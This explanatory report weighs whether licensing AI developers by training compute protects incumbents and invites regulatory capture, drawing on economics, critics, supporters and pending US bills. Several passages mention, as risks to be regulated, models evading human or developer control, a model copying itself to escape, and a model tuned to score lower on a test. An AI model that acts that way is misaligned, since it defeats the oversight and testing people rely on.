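# Whether licensing AI developers by computing power protects incumbents and invites regulatory capture

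## What compute licensing, economic rents and regulatory capture are

Compute licensing is a proposed form of AI regulation in which a company would need official permission to train or release any model that takes more than a set amount of computing power to build. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed the general idea to the US Congress in 2023, asking for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". By December 2026 there was a bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, that would require approval before the release of an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

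Supporters of licensing focus on the dangers of AI. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues worry about models that could let a non-expert make a biological weapon, or that could evade human control. Critics such as Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, focus on who would profit. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he argued that a license is inherently a "vehicle for incumbent enrichment". Incumbents are firms already in the market, and entrants are firms trying to join it. A license might both reduce the danger and enrich its holders, in which case the argument is about how much it would do of each.

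### Why lawmakers count compute

Altman spoke of capabilities, which are hard to write into a statute. The EU's AI Act, a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has since revoked, and a California bill that the governor vetoed all used compute thresholds instead, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

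Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, not the speed at which they are performed. It is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that a single Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, roughly 10,000 such chips would need a year to reach the revoked US order's threshold of 10^26 operations.

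A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. For the usual kind of language model, the rule of thumb is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Each parameter requires about six operations per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

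This early availability is a large part of the appeal. A regulator can test what a model does only once the model exists, and can count its users only after release, but the compute figure is already in the company's budget plan. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud provider renting out the chips can confirm the total without seeing the model's design or data, and that a high threshold leaves out students and small startups because cost rises with compute. They also note that compute is hard to manipulate, since a developer might tune a model to score lower on a particular test, but cutting the compute generally makes the model worse.

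How well compute tracks capability is disputed. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain (2025) compared models' test scores with estimates of their compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, most models below 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing; above that point, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On a test of difficult mathematics problems, the rise was 17 points, with far more scatter. A later paper, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), fitted curves to Epoch AI's data and again found a clear trend on the science questions, but no pattern on that mathematics test or on a second one. Denain also had to leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because compute estimates were unavailable. This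 gap matters because the best models are the ones a license would cover.

The relationship between compute and capability also changes over time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace holds, a developer can match a given model with a tenth of the compute after two and a half years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates somewhat faster algorithmic progress than earlier work did. After a few years, a fixed threshold will therefore miss models with the abilities that led lawmakers to set it.

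Developers can also add capability after the main training run, or take it from another developer's model. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a model may make up for a training run a hundred times smaller by spending more computation on each answer. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes cases where as few as 1,000 such examples were enough to fine-tune a highly capable model. It also notes that distillation cannot directly push past the best existing models, because it needs one of them as the teacher. This matters for competition as well as safety, because a compute threshold will tend to catch the frontier developer, which trains models at or near the highest existing capability, and miss the follower that copies its work cheaply.

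Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds, but only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. Compute correlates with a model's error rate in training, the error rate with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is tight. They would therefore rely on tests of the model itself to decide what its developer must do, and they argue that cruder measures should trigger milder duties. A license can follow that advice if compute determines only who has to apply and testing determines who gets approval, but not if compute determines both.

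### From reporting to quotas

A threshold determines which models a rule covers, but not what the rule requires. The lightest requirement is reporting. Under the EU's AI Act, a company whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission (the Act then adds heavier duties, such as testing and incident reports). A published safety plan is the next step up. The leading American example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed when the law was a year old. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups SB 53 with newer laws in New York and Illinois that also centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An outside audit goes further, because someone other than the company checks the work. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force,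 has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

Under all of these rules, a company that has filed its report, published its plan and paid its auditor may release the model even if the auditor dislikes it, unless another rule lets an official intervene. Each of the three main federal bills of late 2026 would let the government block a release. The MONITOR Act goes further than the other two by requiring approval before release, so a model would stay unreleased if the regulator did nothing. If officials could only block releases, the developer could go ahead while they delayed. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's framework a de facto licensing system.

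Requiring approval before training is more burdensome still. Anderljung and colleagues raised the possibility in 2023, writing of licenses for the deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier models. Regulators could then act before there is a model to steal, leak or misuse, but they would also have no model to test. They would have to decide from the developer's plans, its security arrangements, the behavior of its previous model and the estimated compute. The decision would therefore depend much more on compute, which Heim and Koessler would use only as a first filter.

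Quotas are at the far end of the range. The closest the federal bills come to one is a clause in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Compute is an input, so the clause could be used to cap each company's compute. Depending on how it is drafted, the limit could be a common ceiling, which would let followers catch up with the leader, or a common limit on growth rates, which would preserve the leader's advantage. Neither would cap the number of companies, which is what economists who study licensing usually mean by a quota.

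### Licenses, standards and quotas

People often use "license" for anything from a driving test to a monopoly, and much of the argument over AI licensing depends on which meaning the speaker has in mind. A license is official permission to do something that would be illegal without it, which here means training a model, releasing it or exporting a chip. Its effect on competition depends on whether the rule behind it is a standard or a quota. A standard is a requirement that anyone may meet at a cost, with no limit on how many do. A driver's license enforces a standard, since one person passing the test doesn't make it harder for anyone else to get a license. A quota is a limit on how many permits, models, chips or buildings the authorities will allow, however many applicants qualify.

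The FCC, Wheeler's old agency, ran both systems. It licenses stations to broadcast on particular frequencies, and because two stations cannot share a frequency in the same place, the number of licenses is capped. It also limits the radio signals that household devices may give off, but any number of competing products can meet those limits. Wheeler's favorite example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking doll that had to meet them before it could go on sale.

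An example shows why a quota and a standard affect rivals differently. Suppose twenty people rent out rowing boats on a town's lake, and each clears $30,000 a year, about what they could earn in other work. A twenty-first would earn less, so no one else enters. After some collisions, the town limits the trade to ten permits, which it gives away. With half as many boats on the water, prices rise until each operator clears $50,000 a year.

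Suppose instead that the town had required every operator to keep a rescue launch, at $5,000 a year, and had let in anyone who did. A few operators would give up, and prices would rise until those who stayed cleared $30,000 again after paying for the launch. Visitors pay more under both the standard and the quota, but only the quota keeps out the newcomers who would compete away unusually high earnings.

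In practice, a standard can also limit who operates. The launch costs $5,000 whether an operator has two boats or fifty, so it is a heavier burden on the small operator, and a costly enough standard can drive out all but the largest. Officials' discretion can also keep operators out. Approval by right means that an applicant who meets the written rules gets the permit, while discretionary approval lets officials refuse even then. If a town requires a launch but approves only the operators it already knows, its standard works almost like a quota.

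### Rent, rent-seeking and capture

In the capped version, the operators' extra $20,000 a year is an economic rent, meaning income above what is needed to keep a firm or asset in its present use. The kind at issue here exists because a rule keeps rivals out, and it gives the permit a price. Someone content to run boats for $30,000 a year would pay up to $20,000 for a year's use of a permit. If permits last indefinitely and buyers want a 5 percent return, a permit will sell for as much as $20,000 ÷ 0.05, or $400,000, although it cost the town nothing to issue. Under the launch rule, the permit would have no resale value because a newcomer could get the same right from the town.

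A buyer who pays $400,000 for a license is left with only the ordinary $30,000, because interest on the purchase price offsets the whole rent. The windfall went to the first holder. But the buyer would lose $400,000 if the town lifted the cap, and so has a strong reason to defend it despite never having profited from it.

That fight is rent-seeking, which means spending effort or money to obtain or keep a rent rather than to produce something. The ten operators together have $200,000 a year at stake. The money they spend on lawyers, dinners for councillors or a friendly study of lake safety doesn't add any boats to the lake. An outsider who lobbies for an eleventh permit is also rent-seeking. Buying better boats is not rent-seeking, even if the operator's motive is just as greedy.

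Regulatory capture is regulation directed, in its making or enforcement, toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's, so alleging it accuses the town as well as the operators. Suppose fifteen operators could work the lake safely, but the harbormaster holds the number at ten because the permit holders supply all the accident figures and have hinted at a future job. The permit holders have then captured the harbormaster. If only ten can work the lake safely, the permits still sell for $400,000 each, but nobody has been captured. A rent therefore shows that a limit is binding, but judging whether the limit is a good one requires evidence about collisions.

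An AI license would probably attach to a particular company or model and have no resale market. Any rent would therefore show up in the licensee's prices, profits and share value, mixed with the rewards of better engineering, and would be much harder to see than the price of a boat permit. Competition would also limit the rent. Wheeler observes that users can turn to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and as long as those are good enough for most purposes, a licensee cannot raise its prices far. This weakens Wheeler's own claim that licensing would enrich incumbents, at least where a free model is good enough.

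### What a rule does and why it exists

Much of the debate over AI licensing conflates two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a rule helps incumbents. This can be tested with prices, profits and the number of entrants, without considering anyone's intentions. For example, a rescue-launch rule burdens small operators just as much whether a grieving parent or the owner of the largest fleet wrote it. The second claim is that incumbents obtained the rule in order to benefit from it. Testing this requires evidence of drafts, meetings and donations, and some account of what officials would have done otherwise.

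Altman's request to Congress for licensing is evidence that OpenAI expected to be able to operate under a license, but it is weak evidence of anything more, including his motives. Wheeler writes that protection from competitors is "no doubt important" to those who propose licensing. That may be true, but an executive who sincerely feared the technology would have asked for the same thing, and an executive may well hold both motives without being able to say which one prompted the request.

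A rule that favors incumbents by accident is easier to fix than one they obtained for that purpose. Lawmakers can, for instance, lower the cost for small firms. They need not expect much resistance from incumbents who never sought the advantage, but they would have to overcome opposition from those who did.

Licensing can also come to benefit license holders over time, even if nobody designed it to. By Wheeler's account, the government created broadcast licenses to prevent interference and also meant them to promote diverse voices and fair competition. The licenses gave their holders economic power, which became political power, and over the years the industry had its public obligations weakened or removed. This is one former official's judgment, with no measurement behind it, and Wheeler concedes that AI models are not scarce in the way that airwaves are. Still, the account suggests that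 it matters who will be defending a license in ten years, as well as who wanted it at the start.

### Why compare compute with land

Land use offers far more evidence on such questions than radio does. In most cities, owners need permission to build, and zoning rules limit what can be built on a plot and how large it can be. The official justification is preventing harm to others, such as smoke, traffic, noise or lost daylight, and the US Supreme Court drew on the law of nuisance when it upheld zoning in 1926. The case for AI licensing is likewise that an official should have to approve an activity beforehand when it profits the person doing it but may harm people who have no say.

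The comparison is useful because researchers have measured what these permits do. Thousands of local governments set their own rules, which vary in strictness and in whether approval is by right or case by case, so economists can compare places that are otherwise alike. They can subtract the cost of construction and the value of the land, at the market rate for a little extra land, from the price of a home. They attribute the remainder to limits on building. It is known as the zoning tax, and it corresponds to the $400,000 boat permit. Researchers can also count the shops and builders that enter a market before and after a rule changes, and look up who spoke at the hearing and how the neighborhood voted. Almost none of this evidence is available yet for AI licensing. The three federal bills are still proposals, and Conner notes that as of mid-October 2026 the administration had not released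 the text of the framework it was already applying.

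## The case that licensing protects incumbents

Because there is little direct evidence, critics of AI licensing argue mostly from how other regulated markets have behaved. Their arguments range from the cost of complying to the risk that the regulator comes to depend on the companies it oversees. They disagree sharply about the remedy, with some wanting hardly any new regulation and others wanting more, as long as the AI companies don't write it.

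### From compliance costs to capture

Critics argue that compliance is largely a fixed cost. Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser in Washington, writes in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, can afford to staff a complicated safety framework but a ten-person start-up can't. If testing and documenting a model costs $5 million, that is 0.01 percent of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 25 percent for one that takes in $20 million. Waiting for approval also costs money, and a start-up with one product and a year's cash can't wait long.

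If these costs keep small firms out, the remaining firms face less competition and can charge more. Miller compares this to makers of brand-name drugs designing the approval process for generics. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes an AI market with a lot of competition to lose: five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, about ten more are close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. Cheaper computing would have lowered prices anyway, so competition doesn't explain the whole fall. But R Street's point is also about motive, since companies facing this much competition have good reason to want protection from it.

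Incumbents can then spend part of the resulting rent on defending the rule, as the economists George Stigler and Anne Krueger would have predicted. R Street adds that incumbents already have lobbyists and know lawmakers, while people who have yet to start a company have nobody to speak for them.

Developers know far more about their models than officials do, so officials rely on them when writing the rules. R Street expects companies to use this advantage to define "covered developer" in ways that push the costs onto others. A short-staffed agency would also struggle to check what companies tell it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a plan for mandatory testing under which developers could release a model if the federal testing center missed its deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on the center's staffing.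 Under a rule like the MONITOR Act's, an overstretched agency might instead be tempted to clear its backlog by accepting companies' own test results.

If approval depends on model size, the firms most at risk are those large enough to challenge the leaders but too small to easily absorb the cost. A start-up whose models are below the threshold wouldn't need approval. This weakens the argument conservative commentator Erick Erickson makes in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) that under such a rule, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not."

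David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, has a better version of the argument. In October he objected to a draft bill that would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, and which he attributed to Anthropic. He warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That threshold is a tenth of the one in the revoked US order. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to afford to cross it, so a fixed threshold would cover more and more ordinary firms, even as better algorithms let some capable models stay below it.

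### Narayanan and Kapoor on enforcement and concentration

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that governments couldn't enforce licensing for long, and that the market concentration it caused could make AI more dangerous.

Malicious developers would not apply for a license, so a government would have to monitor data centers for large training runs, which becomes harder as training gets cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, then one of the most capable open-weight language models, was trained on 384 Nvidia A100 chips over 60 days, at a cost that Narayanan and Kapoor put at less than $1 million.

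Falcon is a poor test of a high threshold, though, because its training run comes to about 6 × 10^23 operations at the chips' rated speed, less than a hundredth of a 10^26 threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but they think it would gain a few years at most. A supporter of licensing could accept that estimate and still want those years to prepare for when such models become cheap to build.

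The claim that anyone can build a capable model in secret is also hard to reconcile with the claim that license holders could keep the market to themselves. Both can be true only if the license stops some developers and misses others. That is plausible, since a start-up needs investors and paying customers and so can't hide from a regulator, whereas a criminal group can. The public would then lose competition from start-ups, while much of the danger would remain.

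Narayanan and Kapoor list five dangers that concentration could worsen. When thousands of apps run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in the model can exploit it in every app. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, a candidate who fails one screening may fail them all. A few developers would also decide what chatbots may say, and the opinions in their models' output could shift many people's views. Finally, the licensed companies would gain power in policy debates and could dismiss critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology.

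Some concentration would exist without licensing. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves noted that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 already powered thousands of apps in 2023, so a license would be to blame only for whatever concentration it added. Concentration also reduces some dangers while increasing others. When fewer models are in use, a flaw in one does more damage, but there are also fewer developers who could release something that helps people build a weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer that a mix of academics, companies and nonprofits develop and evaluate the best models, though they don't say who would pay.

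### Critics who want less regulation

Sacks has repeatedly alleged regulatory capture. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* reports that Sacks accuses Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of using fear of AI to win rules so strict that only Anthropic could easily comply. Sacks predicts that models would wait in long queues for approval, as Americans do for driver's licenses at the DMV, while China moves ahead. In September, after Amodei called for the leading companies to slow down together and Altman responded favorably, Sacks told them to slow down without asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would instead rely on product liability, which makes a company pay when its product does harm.

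Erickson explains why liability might harm competition less. An audit costs about the same however few people use a model, but liability grows with what the product does, so a small firm with few users would usually owe little. But liability deters a company only up to the amount it could pay. A start-up whose model contributed to a catastrophe would go bankrupt long before it had covered the damage.

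Erickson cites the precedent of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that controlled US airline routes and fares until Congress deregulated the industry in 1978. In 40 years the Board never approved a new trunk carrier, or major long-distance airline. But it was judging whether a route needed another airline, not whether the airline was safe. Airlines needed a separate safety certificate, which was still required after 1978, when many new carriers entered the market. The Board's record is strong evidence against letting officials decide how many competitors a market needs, but much weaker evidence against safety tests.

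R Street relies on the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" and doesn't accuse safety advocates of bad faith. The theory is named after two groups that gained from bans on Sunday liquor sales: Baptists, who wanted less drinking, and bootleggers, who wanted the legal shops shut. In Reason, a libertarian magazine, Yandle applied it to Altman's call for licensing. On this view, safety advocates make the moral case for licensing and incumbents profit from it, and the two need not conspire. The theory explains how a self-serving rule could pass, but a good rule may well attract both kinds of supporters too, so finding them together doesn't show that the rule is bad.

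R Street favors insurers, voluntary standards bodies and competing private certifiers in place of public regulation. These groups would lose business if their assurances proved worthless. R Street offers credit-rating agencies as a model, an awkward choice because they rated mortgage securities highly before the 2008 financial crisis.

Kahn responds to Sacks that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite the rules they face, although he grants that chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison is limited because restaurants are cheap enough to open that a city can have thousands, while frontier models cost so much that few companies would train one even without rules. Losing two or three of those companies would matter far more than losing two or three restaurants. Amodei himself replies that Anthropic tries to write proposals that spare smaller competitors.

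### Critics who want different regulation

Writers on the left share much of this suspicion but want the government to do more. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the dangers worse, but objects to an industry policing itself, particularly on a plan from the company that is currently winning. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, attributes to AI companies much the same motive that R Street suspects. He says they are competing fiercely with each other and with cheaper Chinese models, and probably aren't profitable.

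The two camps even agree about antitrust. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, much as Sacks does. But the camps disagree about what causes concentration. Sacks expects regulation to create it, whereas Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, blame Congress for leaving search engines, app stores and cloud computing largely alone for decades. They want a new expert agency, the kind of body R Street expects the industry to capture.

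The left also worries about rules that are too weak. Sarah Myers West points out in the AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI* that when OpenAI calls for regulation, it tends to add a qualifier, such as a high threshold, that exempts everything it already sells. Sacks fears a threshold low enough to catch start-ups, so moving it to satisfy one of them makes the other's complaint worse. Likewise, *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) treats voluntary standards under industry control as a way for companies to escape oversight, while R Street recommends voluntary standards as a way to avoid capture. An accusation of capture therefore doesn't settle whether a rule should be stricter or looser.

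### The open-weight objection

Developers of open-weight models have a different complaint, which is that they might be unable to comply however much they spend. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how people use it, suspend an account, fix a flaw or withdraw the model. But once a developer has published the weights, every user can keep a copy and alter it. If a license required continuing control over access, only closed developers could comply, though at some cost. Erickson names Meta, which could afford any audit but releases open models, as the competitor most exposed to an approval process.

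How much licensing burdens open developers depends on its conditions. A 2025 bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would ban the release of a covered model, including open-source release, unless the developer took part in a federal evaluation program and handed over its code, data and weights on request. An open developer could do all of that before publishing. Duties that continue after publication are harder to meet. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill that its sponsor has since revised, counts unauthorized access to a model's weights, or unauthorized changes to them, as a critical safety incident. That definition makes sense for weights that a company keeps secret, but it is hard to apply to weights that anyone may download and change.

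Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* responds that publishing the weights is a business decision, and that a company should have to reduce the risks to an acceptable level whether or not it publishes them. That is reasonable, but if no open-weight model above a certain capability could meet the requirement, the license would amount to a ban on such models. The danger might justify a ban. However, a ban would also remove the free alternative that limits what licensed companies can charge, and Miller expects it to push business users into renting access from companies like Anthropic.

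Nvidia, Palantir and Meta were among the signers of a July 2026 letter that opposed "premature restrictions" on open-weight models on the grounds that they would hurt competition and send users to Chinese systems, as reported by Chow (2026) in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*. OpenAI also signed, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) indicates that Anthropic opposes outright bans too. These positions are evidence against the claim that every leading lab wants open models gone, but the companies could still support narrower conditions that open developers would be unable to meet.

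### What researchers could test

Most of the critics' argument consists of factual claims that researchers can test. They can compare what large and small developers spend on compliance to see whether it is a fixed cost, and they can identify which firms cross a given threshold. The effect on prices is harder to isolate because AI prices are falling quickly for other reasons. A license could hurt customers by slowing that fall, without any visible increase. A better test would compare prices for models that need approval with prices for similar models that don't, or count the companies trying to build a frontier model before and after the rule.

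AI companies lobby even when they have no license to protect, so lobbying spending alone is weak evidence of capture. Stronger evidence would be license holders opposing changes that made entry easier, such as a faster review or a higher threshold. To judge whether the agency depends on companies' expertise, researchers could look at who designs the tests, whether the agency's staff can run them without the company's help, and how often the agency refuses an application.

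Motives are much harder to establish. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's latest proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. This is odd if licensing would benefit every incumbent, though it is what one would expect if licensing would mainly benefit the leading company.

One of these claims can also fail while the others hold. If a high threshold exempts small firms, the argument from fixed costs is much weaker, but the regulator could still come to depend on the few large firms it licenses. And it would still be dangerous for many apps to share one model even if the high cost of chips, rather than a license, had kept competitors out.

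## The case for licensing the most powerful models

Supporters of licensing argue that a model could hurt people who neither built it nor paid for it. Anderljung and colleagues call such harm a negative externality, and they doubt that developers would prevent enough of it on their own. Supporters say officials should check a model before release because some damage would be too large to compensate for and impossible to undo.

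### Why permission would come first

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it could pay, and this limit matters even for a very rich developer. Suppose releasing a model would be worth $2 billion to its developer and another $3 billion to its customers, but has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, twice the total benefit, so the model should not be released. But a developer worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion and it still gains by releasing the model, however strict the liability law. A licensing requirement could prevent the release, provided that the regulator can tell which models carry that 1 percent chance.

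Recalling a model, the obvious alternative to requiring prior permission, can't retrieve weights that have been published or stolen. Even if a model runs only on the company's own computers, someone could use it in an attack before the company switched it off. The case for prior permission is therefore strongest for open-weight models and poorly secured ones.

Anderljung and colleagues add that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, and that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use. They would therefore regulate models that could have dangerous abilities, without waiting for proof that they do. They cite researchers who told a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules. It proposed more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly. But their proposal excludes systems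 built for one purpose, as this one was, because they prefer more targeted rules for them. A high compute threshold would probably miss such systems too.

Unexpected abilities also make licensing harder, because an examiner with a few weeks and a list of tests can overlook what a model can do, just as its developer can. Supporters can reply that an imperfect check still catches some dangerous models, and that a mistaken delay is easier to put right than a mistaken release. The claim about delay is usually true for the company, which loses some months of revenue, but it is less clearly true for everyone else, since patients may die waiting for a drug that the model would have helped discover.

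### From Altman's testimony to a certification process

In May 2023, Altman asked senators to create an agency that could grant and revoke licenses. He also asked for safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and for audits by independent experts. He said that having only a few companies at the frontier carried dangers but also meant there would be fewer to watch. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that the companies would outmaneuver a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

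*Certified Safe* (2024) cites Altman's written answers to the Senate as one piece of evidence of support for "approval regulation". Under this kind of regulation, a firm may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on safety experiments. The report sets out a procedure for AI modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification of new types of aircraft.

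A developer planning a training run above a large compute threshold would first apply for a Training Authorization. In its application, the developer would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities would grow during training, and show that agreed safety and security measures were in place. During training, the regulator would monitor the run and write the requirements for legal release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the developer would get a document stating where and how it could deploy the model and which safety and security duties continued after release.

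Under this procedure, it matters less that there is no model to test before training, because the regulator at first approves only the start of the run and decides about release later, after seeing the results. But the developer designs the experiments, so a regulator without its own experts would have trouble spotting one that is too easy to pass. *Certified Safe* itself counts the lack of reliable experiments and of a complete list of requirements among the main obstacles.

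The report's historical case comes from medicine. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common strep drug after testing its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. The law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to object, which Congress extended to 180 days after the thalidomide disaster.

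The episode is good evidence that companies can skip a cheap and obvious test when no law requires it. It is weaker evidence for licensing AI, because toxicologists already knew how to test for poison, while nobody has a comparable test for whether a model will evade control. *Certified Safe* also credits the FAA's process with a remarkable safety record of two deaths in US commercial aviation between 2010 and the report's publication, with more than ten million flights a year. (A midair collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025.) Pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed a lot to that record, and none of them is part of certifying an aircraft's design.

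Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2025 that would require prior approval. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), an advanced system could not go on sale until it met safety criteria in a program run by the Department of Energy. Testers would try to break the model, and outside evaluators could take part. Under the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the program would also supply Congress with data so that later rules rest on "empirical testing". Such a program could be useful even if its first criteria turned out to be wrong.

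### Amodei's change of position

For several years Amodei asked for much less, for reasons he gives in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026. In 2023 and 2024 he expected serious dangers but couldn't tell what form they would take, so he thought detailed rules would impose pointless work and miss the real risks. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy. He warns that under a fixed list of requirements, 95 percent of the compliance effort could easily go to ones that hardly matter, while some of the biggest risks might not be covered. Anthropic therefore supported laws, such as California's SB 53, that made developers disclose their safety procedures.

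Amodei changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed how dangerous frontier models could be if hackers used them. He now wants a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. The tester could be a public agency like the FAA or a private body that the government authorizes and inspects. Limiting the tests to four risks should reduce the pointless work, but the law might still miss a risk it doesn't name, which is the other problem Amodei identified.

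He takes a different view of the FDA, complaining in the same essay that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. He wants faster approval for medicines that AI helps to discover, explaining that he worries more about AI itself than about its uses in medicine. Supporters cite the FDA as proof that approval works, but on his account it is also an example of how slow approval can become.

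By October, Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, which was considerably narrower than the essay suggested. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, which leaves out automated research. Labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, although a lab might still avoid rehiring a strict one. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained the proposals the company had been advocating since June.

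In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) concludes that Anthropic's business interests outweighed its safety concerns. The company's draft bill fits poorly with the accusation that it wants rules so strict that only it can comply. The draft gives officials a blocking power they could hardly ever use, which would be of little use to a company seeking protection from rivals. Such a company might still want a weak federal law in order to avoid stronger ones, and the draft would override some state AI laws.

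In his November essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei proposed that the government be able to block risky training as well as release, and that evaluators work inside the labs. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor, though he still opposed a general pause. The wait is meant to address the concern that a model can be dangerous even while only its developer is using it, because it may speed up the creation of something more dangerous. A governance framework that the Institute for Security and Technology annotated in June also starts from this possibility. According to the framework, such acceleration would probably increase the competitive pressure on developers and nations.

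### How the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would work

Both bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, but they assign the testing to different people. Under Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, 2026, independent verification organizations would evaluate an advanced model, and the developer would need approval before releasing it. Hashim and colleagues describe this as "a full-on licensing regime". In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had argued that Congress failed by letting technology companies regulate themselves on social media. He liked the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and welcomed the largest companies' requests for regulation, which make critics suspicious.

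Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would do more of the evaluation itself. According to Hashim and colleagues, federal evaluators stationed inside AI companies would test each model before the company used it internally and again before its release to customers. The model would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block its release if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, so a developer with government approval could still owe compensation.

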